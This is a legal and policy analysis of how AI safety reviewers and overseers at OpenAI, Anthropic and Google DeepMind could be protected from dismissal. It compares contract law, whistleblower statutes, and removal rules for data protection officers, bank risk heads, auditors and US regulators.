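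The contract between the two organizations sets the grounds for removal. If the company can end the contract on notice without giving a reason, the evaluator in effect serves at will. A company that accepts a for-cause rule will almost certainly insist on an exception for breaches of security or confidentiality. That is reasonable for someone who may see how an unreleased model works, but the exception could be interpreted as broadly as the Oversight Board's code of conduct. For example, if the evaluator warned a government agency about a dangerous model, the company might call that a breach. The contract would have to specify whom the evaluator may warn, and someone outside the company would have to decide whether she had broken it.

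An evaluator with a firm contract can still lose the access she needs to do her job. Suppose she reports that a new model evades its safety controls, and the company disagrees. The company could keep her on for the rest of the year but give her only the previous model to test. A rule about removal would not apply, because she would still have her position.

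## Can employees who review AI safety be protected from dismissal?

An AI company can promise an employee reviewer that it will dismiss her only for good cause. If it breaks that promise, an American court will usually award her money rather than order the company to rehire her. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind do not appear to have published any such promise to their reviewers. Laws against retaliation are a partial substitute, and some allow a court or agency to reinstate a dismissed employee. These laws protect people who report dangers or violations, but they may not protect someone who only votes against a launch.

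### At-will employment and contracts that limit it

Employment is at will by default in every American state except Montana, which means an employer can dismiss a worker for any reason the law does not forbid, such as discrimination. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, sets out this rule in section 2922 of its Labor Code. In *Tameny v. Atlantic Richfield* (1980), the California Supreme Court added that an employer may not dismiss a worker for refusing to commit a crime. Tameny claimed that the oil company had fired him because he would not help fix gasoline prices.

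A reviewer can negotiate a contract that requires good cause for dismissal or runs for a fixed term, such as three years. California law lets an employer end a fixed-term contract early only for willful breach of duty, habitual neglect or continued incapacity. In *Foley v. Interactive Data* (1988), the court accepted that a promise of good cause can also arise from a company's policies and conduct. Employers can easily prevent this by having new employees sign a statement that they are employed at will.

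A requirement of good cause for dismissal may protect a reviewer less than she expects. In *Cotran v. Rollins Hudig Hall* (1998), an insurance broker had dismissed an executive after two colleagues accused him of sexual harassment, which he denied. The California Supreme Court held that the jury should decide only whether the employer had reached its conclusion in good faith, on reasonable grounds and after an appropriate investigation, not whether the harassment had occurred. Under this test, an AI company that wrongly but reasonably concluded that a reviewer had leaked test results could lawfully dismiss her. The promise of good cause in that case was implied, and the court left room for a stricter test where a contract spells out its terms. A reviewer's contract should therefore provide that a judge or arbitrator decides whether the misconduct took place.

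An employee who wins a suit for breach of contract probably won't get her job back. Section 3390 of California's Civil Code bars courts from enforcing a contract by ordering one person to employ another in personal service. Judges are also reluctant to force people to work together when trust has broken down. She instead receives the pay she would have earned, minus what she earned elsewhere or could have earned with reasonable effort. In *Parker v. Twentieth Century-Fox* (1970), the actress Shirley MacLaine recovered her full guaranteed fee of $750,000 after the studio canceled a musical and offered her a western instead.

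An AI safety researcher may find another well-paid job within weeks, which would greatly reduce her damages. Her largest loss could be unvested company stock. A contract can set a severance payment in advance and let her keep the stock if the company dismisses her without cause. These terms protect her livelihood better than her oversight, because a company that expects to earn billions from a new model can afford to pay one reviewer to leave.

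### Losing the role but keeping the job

Management can also take a reviewer off safety work without dismissing her. If her contract protects only her employment and salary, the company can move her to another team on the same pay, and she has no claim.

OpenAI's 2026 reorganization shows that a rule against dismissal might matter little. The Financial Times reported in August that the company had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks, weeks after the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI denied this. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the newspaper and the company agree that senior staff in existing teams are now separately responsible for subjects such as biological risk and cybersecurity. OpenAI added that these leaders all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Nobody appears to have lost a job, but Constantin argues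 that no single team now has an overview of all the risks.

A reviewer's contract can cover reassignment by specifying her role and treating a major cut in her duties as a dismissal. Senior executives often have a similar clause, which lets them resign and collect severance if the company demotes them. Such a clause makes reassigning the reviewer more expensive but doesn't keep her involved in discussions of the next model.

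### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is an internal panel that reviews test results and recommends safeguards before a release. Caputo found in 2024 that its members had no protection from removal, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) did not add any. Under the framework, the company's leadership, defined as the chief executive or someone he designates, appoints the chair and the other members for one-year terms and may reappoint them. The only visible change, which makes the members slightly less secure, is that the 2025 text doesn't mention consulting the board about appointments. Caputo reported that leadership did so in 2024.

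The chair makes any final decisions for the group, so the chief executive could change its recommendations by replacing one person. He has little need to, because he can reject a recommendation or decide without the group. The framework states that the group cannot "filibuster". The board can reverse his decision, but it may first have to learn that the group disagreed.

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). It had concluded that the existing text, most of it from 2023, no longer fitted its systems. No replacement seems to have appeared by mid-November. OpenAI still applied the existing framework to its flagship model on September 1 (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*), and its news page lists no new version among its posts from October 7 to November 9 (OpenAI, *Safety*).

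OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on November 18, describes new safety reviews at each stage of a model's development. It adds that the company's conclusions "may be reviewed" with the advisory group. The 2025 framework has the group review every release within its scope, so the new wording could mean a smaller role for the group, or it could be loose drafting in a public summary.

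The rewrite is an opportunity to add removal protection, and California law could give such a rule some force. The state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to comply with it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* partly to meet this law, and that document refers to the appendix of the Preparedness Framework that contains the advisory group's rules. If that appendix allowed removal only for cause, dismissing a member over a vote might violate state law as well as company policy. OpenAI could still repeal the rule, but it would have to publish the change and its reasons within 30 days.

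### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic gives one employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, more formal authority than OpenAI gives its whole advisory group. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the officer approves relevant decisions to develop or release models, reviews major contracts and monitors whether safety work has enough resources. The position dates from the policy's first version in 2023, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI.

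The policy describes the officer only as "a designated member of staff". It has no rule on who designates her, how long she serves or who may replace her, so management presumably decides. If the chief executive can replace her, needing her approval may not stop him for long. He also cannot propose changes to the policy without her, and the board then approves those changes in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

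Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Officer, Sam McCandlish, and Jared Kaplan, who succeeded him in October 2024, were harder to dismiss than their title suggests because both are co-founders. A co-founder has a vote on how to use the founders' controlling share, and his departure would attract attention. But he also has a large financial interest in the models he approves, which makes him less independent.

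Anthropic already has a better appointment rule for some of its other reviewers. The trust must approve the outside experts who examine the company's risk reports, and Anthropic excludes organizations with a financial interest in the company. Anthropic could also require the trust's approval to appoint or remove the Responsible Scaling Officer. Management then couldn't replace her on its own, although she might still worry about her salary and her next job at the company.

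### Google DeepMind's councils

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has a Responsibility and Safety Council that reviews research and products against the company's AI principles. Its AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, considers extreme risks from very capable systems. The February 2025 version of Google's Frontier Safety Framework lists both councils among the bodies that may approve the response when a model reaches a warning level. Google does not appear to have published terms of office or removal rules for either council, so management can presumably change their membership at will.

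DeepMind's reviewers in London nevertheless have more job security than their American colleagues. After a qualifying period, British law allows an employer to dismiss someone only for a fair reason, such as misconduct or redundancy, and by a fair procedure. A tribunal can order the employer to take back someone it dismissed unfairly. But the employer can refuse and pay additional compensation instead, so a determined company can still remove a reviewer. The rules also protect only a reviewer's employment, not her seat on a council.

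### Retaliation law

Whistleblower laws forbid employers to punish people for making certain reports. Under these laws, a court can sometimes reinstate a dismissed employee, which it cannot do under an ordinary contract.

| Law | Whom it protects | What the report must concern | Can she get her job back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 | Yes, at least while the case continues |
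| Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code | All employees | A violation of any law or regulation | Yes |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Employees of publicly traded companies and their contractors | Fraud, or a violation of securities rules | Yes |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Employees, contractors, directors, stockholders and others | A breach of the AI Act or other listed EU laws | Depends on national law |
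| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a federal bill) | Employees and contractors | A violation of federal law, a neglected public danger or a security lapse | Yes, if enacted |

SB 53 applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its whistleblower rules cover employees responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents, such as an injury caused by losing control of a model. Members of OpenAI's advisory group should qualify, but a product engineer who notices the same danger by accident probably doesn't and would have to rely on section 1102.5.

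A covered employee may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate the problem. She must have reasonable cause to believe that the danger is real, even if she turns out to be wrong. The law sets a high bar for that danger, defining a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

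If the company dismisses her, she must first show that her report more likely than not contributed to its decision. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. This standard is much harder for an employer to meet than the test in *Cotran*. A judge can also issue a temporary order if there is reasonable cause to believe that the company retaliated, and must consider whether her dismissal will deter her colleagues from speaking up. Unlike a payment two years later, an order within weeks could return her to work before the model's release.

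The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the Enron accounting scandal, has also protected Anthropic's employees since the company's stock offering in November 2026. If an employee tells her manager that Anthropic is misleading investors about its safety tests, the company may not dismiss her for it. In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), a research analyst claimed that UBS had fired him after he complained of pressure to make his reports more favorable. The Supreme Court held that he did not need to prove that UBS had intended to retaliate, though an appeals court later ordered a new trial because of a different jury instruction. A safety reviewer's case would be much like his, except that she would have to connect her complaint to fraud or securities rules.

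Since August 2026, Article 87 of the EU's AI Act has extended the Whistleblower Directive to reports of breaches of the Act. Once an employee shows that she made a protected report and suffered harm, the court presumes retaliation, and the employer must prove that it had justified grounds. The directive lists a transfer of duties as a form of retaliation, so it covers the loss of a role more clearly than American law does. OpenAI names an Irish subsidiary as the provider of its most capable models in the EU. Staff employed in Ireland can rely on Irish whistleblower law, but a reviewer who works for the American company in San Francisco probably can't.

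Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would offer reinstatement and double back pay. Congress does not appear to have passed the bill, which will lapse if it has not passed by the time the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

### When a reviewer only votes no

Suppose a member of an internal review group votes against releasing a model because the tests for misuse are incomplete. She objects that nobody knows whether the model is dangerous, though she has no evidence that it is. The chief executive releases it anyway and does not reappoint her.

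SB 53 may not help her, because incomplete tests alone are not a specific and substantial danger. She would have a better claim if the company's published framework required those tests, since failing to follow the framework violates SB 53. The EU rules would also protect her only if she suspected a breach of the law. If she objected because the model gave harmful advice to teenagers, the harm might be serious but still fall below California's threshold for a catastrophe.

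Her objection can count as a protected report even though she made it as part of her job and her boss already knew the facts. Section 1102.5 expressly covers disclosures employees make in the course of their duties. In *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's* (2023), a case about a bartender who complained to her boss about unpaid wages, the California Supreme Court held that a report to an employer who already knows of the violation is still a disclosure. Courts may well read SB 53 the same way, since it mainly protects people whose job is to find risks. A bare "no" in the minutes would still be weak grounds for a claim, because it discloses nothing.

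A reviewer who wants legal protection should put her reasons in writing, name the danger and the rule she thinks the company is breaking, and send them to someone with authority to act. But this gives her an incentive to exaggerate. If she has found only that the tests are incomplete, the law protects her only if she claims something more serious, such as that the model could kill fifty people. A rule allowing dismissal only for cause would let her report what she found.

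She would also have to show that losing her seat was retaliation. Under section 1102.5, California courts look for a change that materially affects the terms of employment. If she kept her salary, title and normal work, the company could argue that the end of a one-year panel appointment was not such a change.

### Two disputed departures

Timnit Gebru, who co-led a team on AI ethics at Google, left in December 2020 after a dispute over a research paper on the risks of large language models. Google told her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. She set conditions for complying and wrote that if Google did not meet them, she would agree on a date to leave. Google treated this as a resignation, ended her employment immediately and criticized an email she had sent to colleagues. Gebru said Google had fired her. Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI, said she had chosen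 to resign and that the paper ignored relevant research.

None of the laws in the table would clearly have protected her in the dispute over the paper. It covered energy use, bias and misleading text, not lawbreaking by Google or a catastrophe on the scale SB 53 requires. A contract requiring good cause for dismissal would have helped her only if a court accepted that she had not resigned. A right to publish, with an outside panel to settle disputes, would have dealt with the disagreement earlier.

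OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on its team for controlling highly capable AI, in April 2024 for sharing an internal document with three outside researchers. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that June, he said he had removed the sensitive parts before sharing it. He also said he had earlier sent some directors a memo warning that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies, and had received a formal warning for it. According to him, the company said the memo was a major reason it dismissed him instead of warning him again. OpenAI denied that his concerns had led to his departure and disputed many of his other claims.

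Under an ordinary good-cause contract, the main question would have been whether OpenAI reasonably believed that he had leaked confidential information. If SB 53 had been in force, he could have argued that the memo contributed to his dismissal. He would have had to show that his work made him a covered employee, that the directors had authority over him and that the memo described a catastrophic danger. OpenAI would then have needed clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed him for the shared document alone. The federal bill fits his case better because it protects warnings about security lapses that could let someone steal AI technology.

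## Which laws limit the removal of a company's own overseers?

European and American laws restrict how companies can remove four kinds of overseer: data protection officers, heads of risk at banks, compliance chiefs of investment funds, and auditors. Some of these laws limit the reasons for removal, and others require the consent of people outside management. AI laws require companies to publish safety frameworks or undergo audits, but none appears to protect AI safety overseers from removal.

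### Data protection officers

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, requires a company to appoint a data protection officer if its core business involves monitoring people regularly and on a large scale. An AI company with millions of European users will probably need one. The officer advises the company on privacy law, checks whether it complies and deals with the regulator.

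The EU General Data Protection Regulation's *Article 38 Position of the data protection officer* requires a company to give the officer the resources and access she needs, and bars it from instructing her on how to carry out her tasks. She "shall not be dismissed or penalised" for performing them. The rule protects contractors as well as employees.

A company can still remove its data protection officer for a reason unrelated to her role, such as cutting costs, without anyone's approval. Most disputes are therefore about the company's real motive. *Three months' protection indemnity for a dismissed DPO* (2025), by the law firm ALTIUS, describes a Brussels case that the employer lost because it could not prove that the dismissal had nothing to do with the officer's role. The court awarded three months' salary, which was all the officer had asked for. A privacy regulator can also fine a company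 for breaking Article 38 of the GDPR, by up to €10 million or 2 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but the fine does not give the officer her job back.

Germany protects officers much more strongly. A company can remove an officer only for "just cause", the test for firing an employee without notice. The facts must be so serious that nobody could reasonably expect the company to keep her until her notice period ends. The company must also act within two weeks of learning those facts, so it cannot wait to use an old mistake against her until she raises an unwelcome objection. The law protects her employment as well as her role, and the employment protection lasts for a year after she leaves the role.

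The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), approved this stricter rule in *Leistritz AG v LH* (2022). Leistritz, a German company, made its head of legal affairs its data protection officer in February 2018 and gave her notice that July because it planned to outsource her legal work and data protection. The German courts held that the dismissal was void because a reorganization did not count as just cause. Leistritz argued on appeal that the GDPR did not allow Germany to protect officers from dismissals unrelated to their work. The CJEU held that each country may do so, provided that a company can still dismiss an officer who is no longer qualified or does not do her job properly. Germany's Federal Labour Court then followed that ruling, according to the law firm Bird & Bird.

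The CJEU set another limit on this protection in *X-FAB Dresden GmbH & Co. KG v FC* (2023). X-FAB's data protection officer also chaired its works council, the elected body that represents employees. In December 2017, at the request of a state privacy regulator, the company removed him as data protection officer but kept him as an employee. The CJEU held that a just-cause rule cannot protect an officer who has a conflict of interest. An officer has such a conflict if their other duties include deciding why and how the company uses personal data, because they would then be checking their own decisions. The CJEU left the German courts to decide whether chairing the works council created a conflict. In June 2023 the Federal Labour Court found that it did and that the company therefore had good cause to remove him, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Dismissal of a company data protection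 officer*.

AI companies would need the same exception. Without one, a just-cause rule could have kept Sam Altman on OpenAI's safety committee in 2024.

Other European countries can choose a weaker rule. Rainer Silbernagl, a data protection officer at the University of Liechtenstein, sued to establish that he was still employed there. In December 2025 the court that interprets EU rules for Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway gave its opinion in *Rainer Silbernagl v Universität Liechtenstein* (2025). As Poland's privacy regulator summarizes the opinion in *Rules on termination of employment with a DPO need to be clarified* (2026), a country may require just cause or let employers dismiss officers without it, as long as the reason is not the officer's work. Polish law adds nothing to the GDPR's rule, and the regulator has asked the government for more specific protection.

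### When the law can be changed or ignored

The German rule applies to a private company only if the law requires it to appoint a data protection officer. At present, that includes companies with at least 20 employees who regularly process personal data by computer. In December 2025, Germany's federal and state leaders resolved to abolish this national requirement and keep only the narrower one in the GDPR. The officers' professional association, BvD, objected in its *Stellungnahme zur Streichung der DSB Benennung* (2025) that companies would still have the same privacy duties and would need to pay lawyers for advice instead.

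The plan has since become more modest. According to the legal publisher Haufe's *Datenschutzreform der Koalition*, an agreement within the governing coalition in July 2026 called for fewer officers in small and medium-sized companies rather than complete abolition. The government has announced a reform of the data protection act for 2027, but the key points the cabinet has adopted so far concern the regulators, as the news site netzpolitik.org reports in *Bundesregierung will Länder beim Datenschutz entmachten*.

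A large AI company would probably still need a data protection officer under the GDPR, and she would keep her protection. But the debate shows the risk of protecting only the overseers that a law requires companies to have. If an AI safety law did this, lawmakers could end the protection by making the position optional, without debating whether companies should be free to fire overseers.

The rules are stricter for the EU's own institutions, whose data protection officers serve terms of three to five years. An institution can dismiss an officer early only if the officer no longer meets the requirements of the job and an outside regulator, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), consents.

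The European Defence Agency broke this rule in 2025. It asked the regulator for consent to dismiss its officer, missed the deadline for providing more information the regulator had requested, and dismissed him anyway. It then appointed a successor to a four-year term. The agency apologized and explained that it had no experience with the procedure. In *Decision 55/2025 of the European Data Protection Supervisor* (2025), the regulator treated the new appointment as an aggravating factor but issued only a reprimand, which did not restore the officer to his post.

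The EDPS was still examining separately whether the agency had good grounds, so the officer's removal may have been justified. But the agency got the result it wanted without the consent it needed. A consent requirement works much better if removal without consent has no legal effect, which is how Germany treats dismissal without just cause.

### Heads of risk at banks

Like an AI safety overseer, a bank's head of risk tells colleagues when a profitable activity is too dangerous. The EU's Capital Requirements Directive of 2013 does not limit the reasons for removing her, but it takes the final decision away from the executives. Under Article 76(5), a bank may not remove her "without prior approval of the management body in its supervisory function". That body is the supervisory board in a country such as Germany, or the directors who oversee management where a bank has a single board.

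The directive also gives her direct access to these directors, so she can warn them about a risk without going through the chief executive. Her pay must not depend on the performance of the business she monitors. A 2024 revision extends the approval rule to the heads of compliance and internal audit.

The case of Paul Moore at the British bank HBOS suggests why approval matters. Moore, the head of regulatory risk, lost his job in 2004 after warning that the bank's sales culture was creating serious risks. Moore said the chief executive, James Crosby, told him the decision was Crosby's alone. Crosby rejected Moore's allegations when they became public in 2009, and an earlier investigation by the accounting firm KPMG had supported the bank. By then HBOS had nearly collapsed, and a rival had taken it over. Under the later EU rule, Crosby would have needed approval from directors who did not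 run the bank. They might have approved Moore's removal, but they would have had a reason to ask him first what he had found.

The directive does not void a removal made without the supervisory directors' approval. A banking regulator can act against the bank, but national law determines whether the head of risk can get her job back. The supervisory directors can also approve her removal simply because they are tired of her warnings, so her job security depends on how independent they are.

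### Compliance chiefs of investment funds

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 38a-1 in December 2003, after scandals in which fund managers let favored clients profit at the expense of ordinary investors. The rule requires every mutual fund to have a chief compliance officer. Most funds have few or no employees of their own. A separate company, the adviser, manages the fund's investments and often employs the compliance officer who has to check the adviser's conduct.

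The rule deals with this conflict by giving the fund's board control of the position. The board can remove the officer, and no one else can do so without its approval. Either way, a majority of the directors who are independent of the adviser must agree. The same directors must approve her appointment and pay, and she must meet them without management at least once a year. The law does not prohibit any particular ground for removal, which is also true for European banks.

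The rule also prohibits anyone at the fund or its adviser from coercing or misleading the officer. The SEC brought its first case under this provision in 2013, against Carl Johns, a portfolio manager who had altered documents to hide his personal trades from a compliance chief. He agreed to pay more than $350,000. However, the rule gives the officer no right to reinstatement, and it protects only her role at the fund. The adviser may be able to end her employment, and she would then lose her salary and her office but keep her title until the board acted.

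AI companies could copy the rule that an overseer's pay, as well as her removal, needs approval. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust would then approve the salary of the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, and management could not punish her with a smaller raise or bonus.

### Auditors

An outside auditor checks whether a company's accounts are accurate, and the company she checks pays her. The EU's Audit Directive of 2006 allows a company to dismiss its auditor early "only where there are proper grounds". Article 38 of that directive adds that "divergence of opinions on accounting treatments or audit procedures" is not a proper ground. (The GDPR's rule on data protection officers happens to have the same article number.)

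This is the closest existing rule to what an AI safety overseer needs, because it expressly bars removal over the kind of dispute that is likely to lead to it. An equivalent rule would bar a company from removing a safety committee member because she disagreed about how dangerous a model was or what tests it required.

The directive leaves the remedy largely to each country. In Germany, a company can withdraw an audit engagement only after a court has appointed another auditor, for example because the first one appears biased. Britain kept the EU rule after Brexit, but stockholders there can remove an auditor by majority vote. If they do so over an accounting disagreement, the law treats the removal as unfair to some of the stockholders, and those stockholders, but not the auditor, can sue the company on that ground.

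When an auditor leaves before the end of her term, she and the company must both explain why to the authority that oversees auditors. The company therefore cannot hide a dispute from the regulator by agreeing with her on a friendly departure. But it can still choose a different auditor when her term ends, which may be after only one year. Large listed companies and banks must change auditors anyway, normally after ten years at most.

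### Limited grounds, outside approval or disclosure

| Overseer | Who must approve removal | Barred grounds | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection officer under the GDPR | Nobody outside management | Performing her tasks | Compensation under national law; fines |
| Data protection officer in Germany | Nobody outside management | Anything short of just cause | The dismissal is void |
| Head of risk at an EU bank | The directors who supervise management | None | Action by the regulator; otherwise national law |
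| Compliance chief of a US fund | The fund's board, including most of its independent directors | None | Action by the SEC |
| Auditor in the EU | Varies by country | Anything short of proper grounds, including disagreement over accounting or audit procedures | Varies by country; both sides must explain the departure to the oversight authority |

The privacy and audit rules limit the grounds for removal, and the audit rule also requires disclosure. The bank and fund rules give the decision to another body.

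Limits on the grounds for removal take effect slowly, because a court usually rules only after the overseer has gone. Leistritz dismissed its officer in July 2018, and the CJEU ruled almost four years later. An AI company could release several generations of models in that time. Disputes over AI safety are also harder for judges to assess than an auditor's claim that a company misstated its profits. Accounting standards are detailed and widely accepted, but specialists still disagree about how to test an AI model for dangerous behavior, so a company could more easily present a dispute over safety as a complaint about the overseer's competence.

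Requiring another body to approve removals suits a safety board best. That body can stop a removal before it happens and hear from the overseer while she still has access to the evidence. It can also refuse if it finds the chief executive's explanation unconvincing, without having to prove a bad motive.

How much the bank rule protects an overseer depends on which body must approve the removal. The rule would help OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, whose chair the chief executive can replace on his own. If he needed the consent of the Safety and Security Committee, he would have to tell its members about a dispute they might otherwise never hear about. The rule would not protect the committee's own members, because the board that would have to approve their removal can already remove them. They need an approving body with no stake in the company's sales, and OpenAI has none at present. At Anthropic,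 the trust could approve changes to the board's safety and risk committee, though a charter clause giving it this power might be challenged under section 141(c).

Limiting the grounds for removal is still a useful addition, because a body that has to approve removals needs a standard to apply. The audit rule offers a simple one. If the charter stated that disagreement over safety is never a reason for removal, directors who wanted to please the chief executive would at least have to find and defend a different reason.

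Disclosure is the weakest technique because it doesn't stop anyone from removing an overseer. But it costs companies little, and American securities law already requires it of listed companies when they change auditors. The company must report, normally within four business days, any serious disagreements it had with the former auditor over about the past two years. It must also publish a letter from the former auditor stating whether the auditor agrees with the company's account.

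A similar rule covers directors, and it has applied to Anthropic since its stock offering. If a director resigns over a disagreement with the company or is removed for cause, the company must describe the circumstances and publish any letter she writes about them. If the trust removed one of its directors without cause, Anthropic would have to report only that she had left and when. The rule does not cover a director who loses only her committee seat, so investors might not learn that the safety and risk committee had a new member until the next annual proxy statement. An AI company could close both gaps by promising to publish the reasons for every removal from a safety committee, along with the member's reply.

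### What AI laws require

The EU's AI Act requires companies that use high-risk AI systems, such as software for screening job applicants, to have competent people with enough authority oversee those systems. Apart from its protection for whistleblowers, the Act has no rule on removing those people.

The code of practice that accompanies the AI Act comes closer to limiting removal. Developers of general-purpose models can sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the Act, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have done so. Developers of the most capable models agree to assign responsibility for overseeing serious risks, for example to a board committee, and to give the staff who assess those risks enough independence to avoid bias. They also promise not to retaliate against people who report such risks to the authorities. A regulator could object that a reviewer whom the head of product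 can dismiss at any time is not independent enough. But the code does not set terms of office or require cause or anyone's approval for a removal.

California's SB 53 protects an overseer's tenure only if the company chose to include that protection in its published safety framework. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also relies on published frameworks and incident reports and does not appear to protect overseers from removal.

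SB 813, a California bill from 2025, does not appear to have become law. As introduced, it would have let private organizations certify AI developers, and certified developers would have gained some protection from lawsuits. The state could have withdrawn an organization's authority if it lost its independence from the industry. That would have given certifiers a reason to stay independent, but a developer could still have left a strict certifier for a more lenient one, and the bill gave no job protection to the people doing the certifying.

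Illinois's SB 315 provides for independent audits of AI developers. Experience with financial auditors suggests that such a law should also restrict how a company can replace its auditor, because the company may otherwise drop one who finds too many problems. SB 315 doesn't appear to contain an equivalent of the EU's ban on dismissing auditors over professional disagreements, though adding one would take a sentence or two.

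The White House Accord of September 29, 2026, which OpenAI, Anthropic and four other technology companies signed, calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The auditor and committee members hold two of the positions that most need protection, but the accord is not known to limit their removal. Committee members will therefore depend on each company's charter and bylaws, and auditors on their contracts. The accord is also voluntary and, as the Associated Press reported, amounts to the companies policing themselves, so a dismissed committee member could not enforce a tenure clause in court even if the accord had one.

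## How do tenure rules for public bodies differ from company rules?

A public official's tenure usually rests on a statute, which the person who wants to dismiss her cannot change alone. A company overseer's tenure rests on a charter, bylaw or contract, which the company's directors and stockholders can amend. Statutory protection long made American regulators look like a natural model for AI overseers, but in June 2026 the Supreme Court held that Congress may not protect the leaders of the Federal Trade Commission from dismissal by the president. The leaders of most similar agencies have probably lost their protection too. The ruling rests on the president's constitutional powers, so a private company can still adopt the kind of rule that the Court struck down.

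### How American regulators gained tenure

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust and consumer protection law, follows the classic American model. Five commissioners run it, serving staggered seven-year terms, and no more than three may belong to the same party. Under a 1914 statute, the president could remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", which does not include disagreement over policy. The staggered terms also made it slow to replace a majority by waiting for terms to expire, as on a company's classified board.

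The U.S. Constitution has no express rule on dismissing officials apart from impeachment, so the courts had to decide whether Congress could limit the president's power to remove them. In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Supreme Court struck down a law that required the Senate's consent before the president could remove a postmaster. The law resembled the EU rule that bank executives cannot remove the head of risk without the supervisory directors' approval. Congress could not impose a consent rule on the president, although a company may adopt one for its own staff.

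In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), however, the Supreme Court upheld statutory limits on the president's power to remove FTC commissioners. President Franklin Roosevelt had dismissed one commissioner, William Humphrey, without giving any of the causes listed in the statute. Humphrey died a few months later, and his executor sued for the unpaid salary and won. The Court reasoned that the FTC's work was mostly like that of a legislature or a court, so the president did not need to control it.

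According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the courts at first applied this ruling broadly to agencies run by several members. The Supreme Court began to narrow it in the 1980s. In *Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020), the Court held that Congress could not give tenure to an official who ran a powerful agency alone. The only two exceptions it recognized to the president's power to dismiss at will were for expert bodies with several members and no substantial executive power, and for lower-ranking officials with limited duties and no authority over policy.

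### The FTC loses its protection

In March 2025 President Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He did not accuse them of misconduct or neglect, but told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued, and a district court reinstated her. The U.S. Supreme Court suspended that order while it considered the case, so she was out of office for most of the dispute. On June 29, 2026, the Court ruled against her by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*.

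Chief Justice John Roberts argued that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, who cannot carry out the laws alone. Other officials act on his behalf, Roberts reasoned, and he can answer to the voters for their work only if he can dismiss them. The FTC writes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues them for penalties. The Court counts all of this as executive power, so it struck down the commissioners' protection from removal and overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*.

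Roberts also argued that limits on removal do not free an agency from politics and often make it more dependent on Congress. A similar objection applies to AI companies, because an overseer the chief executive cannot dismiss may still depend on whoever renews her term or pays her.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, pointed out that Congress had been creating independent agencies since 1887 and argued that the early history was too mixed to support a firm rule. She also asked why only an agency that influences monetary policy should be exempt. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the majority, thought Congress might never have given these agencies so much power if it had known presidents would control them.

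The Court ruled only on the FTC, but the Congressional Research Service expects that the president will be able to remove members of dozens of similar agencies at will. The Court left open whether Congress may protect judges of specialized courts, such as the Tax Court, from removal. It also did not directly address lower-ranking officials, but the decision may affect the tenure of ordinary civil servants.

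The president could probably dismiss the commissioners of a future federal AI regulator at will if they could write binding rules for developers or sue them. Members of a body that only investigated AI accidents and published its findings might keep their tenure protection, because the Court contrasted the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature".

Congress can still make dismissals less useful to a president. For example, the Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a minimum number of members to be present before an agency can act. A president who emptied the seats would need the Senate to confirm successors before the agency could act again. An AI company could similarly require a full safety committee to review every release beforehand, but this would achieve little if the board could fill the empty seats immediately.

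### Lisa Cook and the Federal Reserve

The Federal Reserve was the exception. In August 2025 Trump tried to fire Lisa Cook, one of its governors, whose 14-year term runs until 2038. He wrote that she might have made false statements on mortgage agreements in 2021, before she joined the central bank. Cook denies this and argues that he wants to remove her because he disagrees with her decisions on interest rates.

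In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), decided the same day as Slaughter's case, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the Federal Reserve's protection by five votes to four. Roberts reasoned that Congress had kept national banks out of the president's control since 1791 and that the Federal Reserve continued this tradition. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) notes that Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who dissented, saw a "serious tension" between the two decisions. For now, the Federal Reserve is the only agency with such an exception.

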